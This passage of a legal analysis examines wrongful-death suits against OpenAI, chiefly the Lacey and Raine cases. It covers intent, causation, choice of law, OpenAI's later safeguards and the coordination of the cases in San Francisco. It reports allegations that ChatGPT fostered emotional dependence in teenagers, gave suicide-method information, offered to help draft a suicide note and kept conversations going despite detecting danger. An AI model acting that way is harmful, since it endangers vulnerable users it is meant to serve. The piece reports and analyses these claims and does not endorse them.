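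The plaintiffs' lawyers could look for intent in OpenAI's earlier decisions. They would need evidence of the kind of conduct the Raine family alleges, that OpenAI instructed its models to keep conversations about suicide going. Even if that allegation is true, it suggests that OpenAI accepted a risk to users, perhaps recklessly, not that it wanted any of them to die. A judge could also treat ChatGPT's words as if an OpenAI employee had written them, which would make the company responsible for the words but wouldn't show that anyone intended their effect. In their petition to coordinate the cases, the lawyers acknowledged that appellate courts had given little guidance on harms from chatbots.

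The presumption may also add little. It applies only if Lacey proves that OpenAI deliberately aided a suicide, and that proof would also let him argue for the more generous rule on intentional harm. Without it, he has to establish negligence in the ordinary way.

The closest older case is *McCollum v. CBS*, the 1988 decision about Ozzy Osbourne's music. John McCollum, 19, died by suicide after hours of listening to Osbourne's records, and his parents sued Osbourne and his record company. The California Court of Appeal held that the First Amendment protected the songs and that the suicide was not a foreseeable result of releasing them. It also rejected the parents' argument under section 401, because the defendants had not intentionally taken part in any particular person's suicide.

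Lacey has a much stronger case on foreseeability than McCollum's parents did, because ChatGPT was allegedly in a live exchange with his son. His case on intent may be weaker than theirs, because Osbourne and his record company chose the words they released, while no one at OpenAI wrote or approved the replies to Amaurie.

### OpenAI's answer in the Raine case

No answer from OpenAI to the Lacey complaint has come to light, but the company has set out its position on causation in a separate lawsuit, *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT advised him on methods and offered to help draft a suicide note, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a post on a University of Minnesota law journal's website.

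In its answer on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called Adam Raine's death a tragedy but said that ChatGPT had not caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), two of its main arguments were that Adam had told ChatGPT he had shown significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that OpenAI also said Adam told ChatGPT in his last days and weeks that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted.

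OpenAI also blamed Adam Raine's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*. OpenAI's terms of use forbade asking for advice about self-harm and told users not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth, according to a *Guardian* report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

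The argument about earlier risk factors is the most serious of these, because Adam might have died even without ChatGPT, although a vulnerable person can be easier to harm. The referrals show that OpenAI had a safeguard, but they also suggest that ChatGPT detected the danger many times and continued the conversation. The misuse defense is weaker. California law requires makers to anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse, and OpenAI's rule against asking about self-harm shows that it expected some users to do so. The terms may not bind a teenager, because California generally lets minors cancel their contracts.

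Jay Edelson, the Raine family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way the company had designed it to work. The Decoder reported that he and the family also accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the parents had quoted the chats selectively, and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal. A December update to the post said the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. Their willingness to release most of the record makes it less likely that they relied on misleading excerpts.

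Both the Raine and Lacey families allege that ChatGPT built an emotional bond with their son and then gave him information about a suicide method, but the Raines have a much fuller record of this. Adam Raine used ChatGPT for about seven months, while Lacey's lawyers describe weeks of growing dependence. According to Fortune (2025), Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems identified 377 messages with self-harm content.

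The missing chats could also hurt OpenAI. OpenAI could count more than 100 referrals to help in Adam's chats because it had his full history. If it has no copies of the chats Amaurie deleted, it cannot show that ChatGPT urged him to seek help in them, or that he described an illness that began before he used ChatGPT.

### California's AI defense law and the role of Georgia law

A California law, AB 316, bars companies that develop or use an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, seven months after Amaurie died and almost two months after his father sued. California statutes generally do not apply to past events unless the legislature clearly says so. But Amaurie's father could argue that AB 316 only governs which defenses a company may raise at a future trial, so a judge might still apply it.

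AB 316 would probably change little. Under the law, a company can still dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that other people were at fault, and OpenAI made similar arguments in the Raine case. The law would matter most if OpenAI argued that ChatGPT was an independent actor whose answers broke the chain of causation. It would not establish the intent that Lacey must prove under section 401.

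Amaurie lived and died in Georgia, so OpenAI could also ask the judge to apply that state's law to some issues. California judges normally use their own state's law unless a party shows that another state's law differs and that the other state has an interest in applying it. If both states have an interest, the judge considers which state's policy would be harmed more if its law did not apply, and the answer can differ by issue.

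Georgia law would be riskier for Lacey than California law. Georgia courts generally treat suicide as an intervening act that ends liability, with narrow exceptions, and the state's Supreme Court reaffirmed that rule in 2017. Georgia's strict liability statute covers property "sold as new", which may exclude a free chatbot. The state also bars recovery when the injured person was at least 50 percent at fault, while California only reduces the damages. But Georgia's wrongful-death damages are more generous because they cover the full value of the dead person's life, not just what the survivors lost.

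California has a good claim to apply its law to how a San Francisco company designed and tested its product. OpenAI's terms also specify California law, although that clause may not cover a father's wrongful-death claim. Georgia's best argument is that the injury happened there. In 2010 the California Supreme Court applied an Oklahoma law that protected a manufacturer, because the plaintiff had been exposed to asbestos in Oklahoma. The same question may arise for plaintiffs abroad. Charbel Habib, who blames ChatGPT for the death of his 15-year-old son Mathias, lives in Lebanon, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

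## OpenAI's response and the court proceedings

When the seven suits became public in November 2025, OpenAI called the situations "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings to understand the details, Ortutay reported. It also said it trains ChatGPT to recognize signs of distress and guide people toward real-world support. The statement covered all seven cases, and OpenAI does not appear to have commented publicly on Amaurie Lacey's case in particular, then or in the year since, so it has neither confirmed nor disputed the messages his father's lawyers quote.

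OpenAI gave far more detail about Adam Raine than about Amaurie in the court answer that Bloomberg Law reported later that month. But in Raine's case it had to respond to a complaint, and it had all of his chats. Companies often say nothing about a pending lawsuit, so OpenAI's silence about Amaurie is poor evidence of what happened to him.

### Changes to ChatGPT after June 2025

OpenAI has changed ChatGPT considerably since Amaurie died. On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, it published the post *Helping people when they need it most*, as Bloomberg Law noted. OpenAI wrote that since early 2023 it had trained its models not to give instructions for self-harm and to direct users to help. It conceded that these safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation went on. For example, ChatGPT might suggest a hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but break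 OpenAI's rules many messages later.

The weakness OpenAI described resembles what Lacey alleges about the final chat, in which ChatGPT hesitated and then answered. But that weakness mainly affects single long chats, and Amaurie opened four separate chats that day. Whether it explains the final chat depends partly on how long that chat was, which the lawyers have not said.

OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September 2025. A parent and a teenager can link their accounts, and the parent can then set quiet hours or turn off ChatGPT's memory but cannot read the chats. If OpenAI's systems detect a possible risk of self-harm, a small team reviews the case and alerts the parent if it finds signs of acute distress. Of OpenAI's changes, this alert comes closest to addressing Lacey's complaint that the final chat set off no alert. It would have helped only if he and his son had already linked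 their accounts and a reviewer had acted within hours.

On 3 October OpenAI updated GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. It published measurements on 27 October:

- Clinicians who compared answers in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52 percent fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o.
- In automated tests on such conversations, the updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the August version of GPT-5.

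The comparison with GPT-4o is useful to Lacey because his son allegedly used that model. But OpenAI designed the tests around hard cases, so the figures do not show how often GPT-4o failed in ordinary use, or how the version running on 1 June 2025 would have scored. A 52 percent reduction also leaves nearly half of the bad answers.

On 20 January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out age prediction, which estimates from an account's activity whether its user is under 18. If the estimate is under 18 or uncertain, ChatGPT applies stricter limits on sensitive content. Adults wrongly placed under these limits can verify their age. Altman had written in September 2025 that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with minors. He also said that OpenAI would try to contact the parents of a minor with suicidal thoughts, and the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent. Whether these measures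 protect a 17-year-old like Amaurie would depend largely on how well the system distinguishes older teenagers from young adults, and OpenAI's launch announcement gave no error rate.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It had first removed the model in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, but restored it for paying subscribers within days because many of them complained. When it announced the final removal, OpenAI said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day and that newer models had improved, but it did not mention the lawsuits.

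GPT-4o's withdrawal from ChatGPT could make the case harder to investigate. Lacey's experts might want to test how the model responded to messages like Amaurie's, but they can no longer do so in the app. Developers could still access versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API when it left ChatGPT, but those may differ from the version and settings that ChatGPT used in June 2025. The experts would probably need OpenAI to supply that version and its settings.

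### How Lacey can use the later changes

These changes don't by themselves prove that GPT-4o was unsafe, although a jury might see them as an admission. A company may improve a reasonably safe product when its technology gets better or the public becomes worried. A new feature also doesn't show that OpenAI could have built it earlier. The October results, for example, came from a model that OpenAI had not yet released when Amaurie died. But OpenAI would struggle to argue that parental controls weren't technically feasible before his death, because they arrived less than four months after it and rely largely on ordinary account settings.

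California law also restricts this evidence. Section 1151 of the Evidence Code bars plaintiffs from proving negligence with safety measures taken after an injury. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that this restriction does not apply to strict liability. Lacey could therefore cite parental controls to support his claim that ChatGPT was defective, but not to prove that OpenAI was negligent. He could still cite them in the negligence claims for another purpose, such as showing that they were feasible if OpenAI denies it.

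This makes the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product more important. Lacey could lose much of the benefit of OpenAI's later changes, as well as the advantages of strict liability, if the judge decides that ChatGPT is a service and leaves him only his negligence claims.

### The fight over coordination

On 14 November 2025, eight days after suing, Lacey and the six other plaintiffs who shared his lawyers petitioned to have their cases and the Raines' heard by one judge. California allows this, which it calls coordination, when lawsuits in different courts share important questions of fact or law. The judge who decides on it also considers convenience, the stage each case has reached, the risk of conflicting rulings and the prospects of settlement. The petition went to the Judicial Council, the policymaking body of the state's courts, which in December assigned a judge to consider it, according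 to Law360.

In the memorandum reproduced with the Superior Court of California order, the petitioners argued that all eight cases involved the same defendants and the same version of ChatGPT. They expected to collect terabytes of records and question at least 20 OpenAI employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, many of them repeatedly if the cases stayed separate. They also warned that different judges might rule differently on the same new legal questions, and said that large groups of injury cases rarely settle until a court brings them together.

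Their best precedent was *McGhan Medical Corp. v. Superior Court*, a 1992 decision involving about 600 breast implant lawsuits. The trial judge had refused coordination because the cases involved different implants, manufacturers and injuries. The Court of Appeal disagreed, reasoning that one judge could manage the preparation for trial and separate out any case that needed different treatment. The ChatGPT plaintiffs had more in common than the implant plaintiffs, since they were all suing one company over one chatbot.

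They exaggerated the similarity, though, when they wrote that the cases had no appreciable differences beyond a short list of ages and claims. OpenAI changed GPT-4o several times in spring 2025, and the alleged injuries ranged from suicides to delusions. Those differences matter more at trial than during pretrial preparation, so they were a weak reason to deny coordination.

OpenAI filed a brief supporting the petition. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, the executor of Suzanne Adams's estate. Adams was an 83-year-old Connecticut woman killed by her son, and her estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions (Fortune, 2025). The estate is also suing Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner. The law firm Edelson represents both the bank and the Raines, which is consistent with the report in *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (Daily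 Journal, 2026) that one plaintiffs' lawyer objected.

Murphy's order does not give OpenAI's reasons or its opponents', but the history of the cases suggests some. OpenAI would have to argue each legal defense only once, and a victory could apply to every plaintiff. It had also filed its own motion to pause proceedings. In a related federal case, it later argued that the court should defer to the coordinated state cases, which suggests it wanted to litigate in as few courts as possible.

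The Raines probably had the most to lose from delay, because theirs was the oldest case and OpenAI had answered their complaint in November. That answer also weakened one of the petitioners' arguments. When the petitioners filed, they could say that all eight cases were in their infancy and that OpenAI had not answered any complaint, but OpenAI answered the Raine complaint eleven days later.

### Judge Murphy's order

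Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court heard arguments on 30 January 2026 and granted the petition in an order dated 3 February. He found the cases complex, a formal category for lawsuits that need unusually close management, and recommended San Francisco as the site. The proceeding is called the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431.

The order covered 12 cases: the eight in the original petition (including Lacey's), the Adams estate's suit, and three others, *DeCruise*, *Jacquez* and *Gray*. The Daily Journal reported 13, and may have counted a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton that was on a list the petitioners emailed to the court. Murphy left that suit out because he had no evidence that the petitioners had given proper notice, but he allowed them to raise it with the next judge. *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability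 Actions Involving ChatGPT* (Mealey's, 2026) described an initial batch of 10 when the Judicial Council acted in March.

Murphy also paused all twelve cases until a permanent judge took over. During the pause, nobody could file a discovery motion or continue a challenge to a complaint, which delayed both OpenAI's attempt to have claims dismissed and the families' efforts to force it to hand over records. Parties that had already exchanged requests for evidence still had to discuss any disagreements in good faith.

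Those records may include some of Amaurie's missing chats. OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days. But in May 2025 a federal judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit ordered it to keep chats that users had deleted, an obligation that lasted until 26 September. OpenAI has said that it still stores limited user data from April to September 2025 because of that case. If Amaurie deleted his conversations in the weeks before he died, copies may exist. His father would have to ask for them, and OpenAI could argue that it kept them only for the copyright dispute, so he might need a ruling from the new judge.

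### What remains separate

The coordinated lawsuits remain separate and do not become a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone affected. Lacey still has his own complaint, and any damages would depend on his own losses and his son's. A jury finding that ChatGPT caused Zane Shamblin's death would not establish that it caused Amaurie's. The petitioners acknowledged, citing *McGhan*, that coordinated cases don't have to be tried together or in the same place.

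The judge can decide shared legal questions once, including whether ChatGPT is a product and whether Section 230 or the First Amendment protects OpenAI. The plaintiffs can also share evidence about how OpenAI designed and tested GPT-4o. Lacey must separately prove what ChatGPT wrote to his son, how it affected his son, and that a safer design would have saved him. If Georgia law governs any of Lacey's claims, a ruling for the other plaintiffs under California law may not help him.

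Sharing the work with other plaintiffs lets Lacey's father use testimony from OpenAI's employees without paying for all of it himself. His case was already in San Francisco, so it stays in the same courthouse. But he gives up some control over timing and strategy. In large coordinated proceedings, judges often try a few representative cases first while the remaining plaintiffs wait. California's social media addiction suits reached their first jury verdict in March 2026, about three years after they were coordinated.

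A judge may exclude expert evidence in some of the cases. The petitioners expected both sides to challenge each other's experts in *Sargon* hearings, which are named after a 2012 California Supreme Court decision and let a judge exclude expert opinions that rest on speculation. Such a hearing could be especially important for Lacey, because he needs an expert to connect ChatGPT's messages to his son's depression, and the lawyers have few of those messages.

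### The proceeding under Judge Schulman

The case then went to Judge Ethan Schulman of the same court. In August 2026 he approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, with four lead lawyers, one liaison and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Lead lawyers in such proceedings usually direct strategy and argue the shared motions, with help from the steering committee. The liaison usually handles communication with the court and the other firms.

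The plaintiffs had proposed the arrangement jointly, so the firms that disagreed about coordination in January may have settled some of their differences. Even so, Schulman told the lawyers to work together "without undue disagreement or delay" and said he would restructure the team if they failed to cooperate.

The group had also grown to 33 suits by 1 December 2026, according to the San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Charbel Habib brought one of them over the death of his son Mathias in April 2026, two months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Mathias's conversations that spring must therefore have involved a later model. The original petitioners relied on having used the same version of ChatGPT, but evidence about GPT-4o will apply to a smaller share of the cases as newer ones join.

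In filings in the coordinated proceeding, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). No ruling on whether ChatGPT is a service or a product has become public.

The cases were still pending on 1 December 2026, when KQED reported on them, and Lacey's allegations had not been tested in court after more than a year. By then there was no public sign of a ruling on a demurrer or a discovery dispute, a selection of test cases, a trial date, a settlement, or a master complaint, which would set out the plaintiffs' shared allegations in one document.

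### Parallel cases

*Lyons v. OpenAI*, the federal suit by the estate of Adams's son, may produce a ruling on ChatGPT's design before Schulman issues one, though it would not bind him. Judge Richard Seeborg allowed that suit to proceed in April 2026. He noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks a company knew about, and that the known risks may differ for self-harm and violence against others, the Daily Journal reported. That distinction could also limit how much Lacey can rely on the Adams estate's case.

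*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly accusing it of making unfounded claims about safety. Florida had sued in June, and California's attorney general followed in November, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). These suits could uncover internal documents that help Lacey, but they cannot decide his claim or prove what caused his son's death.
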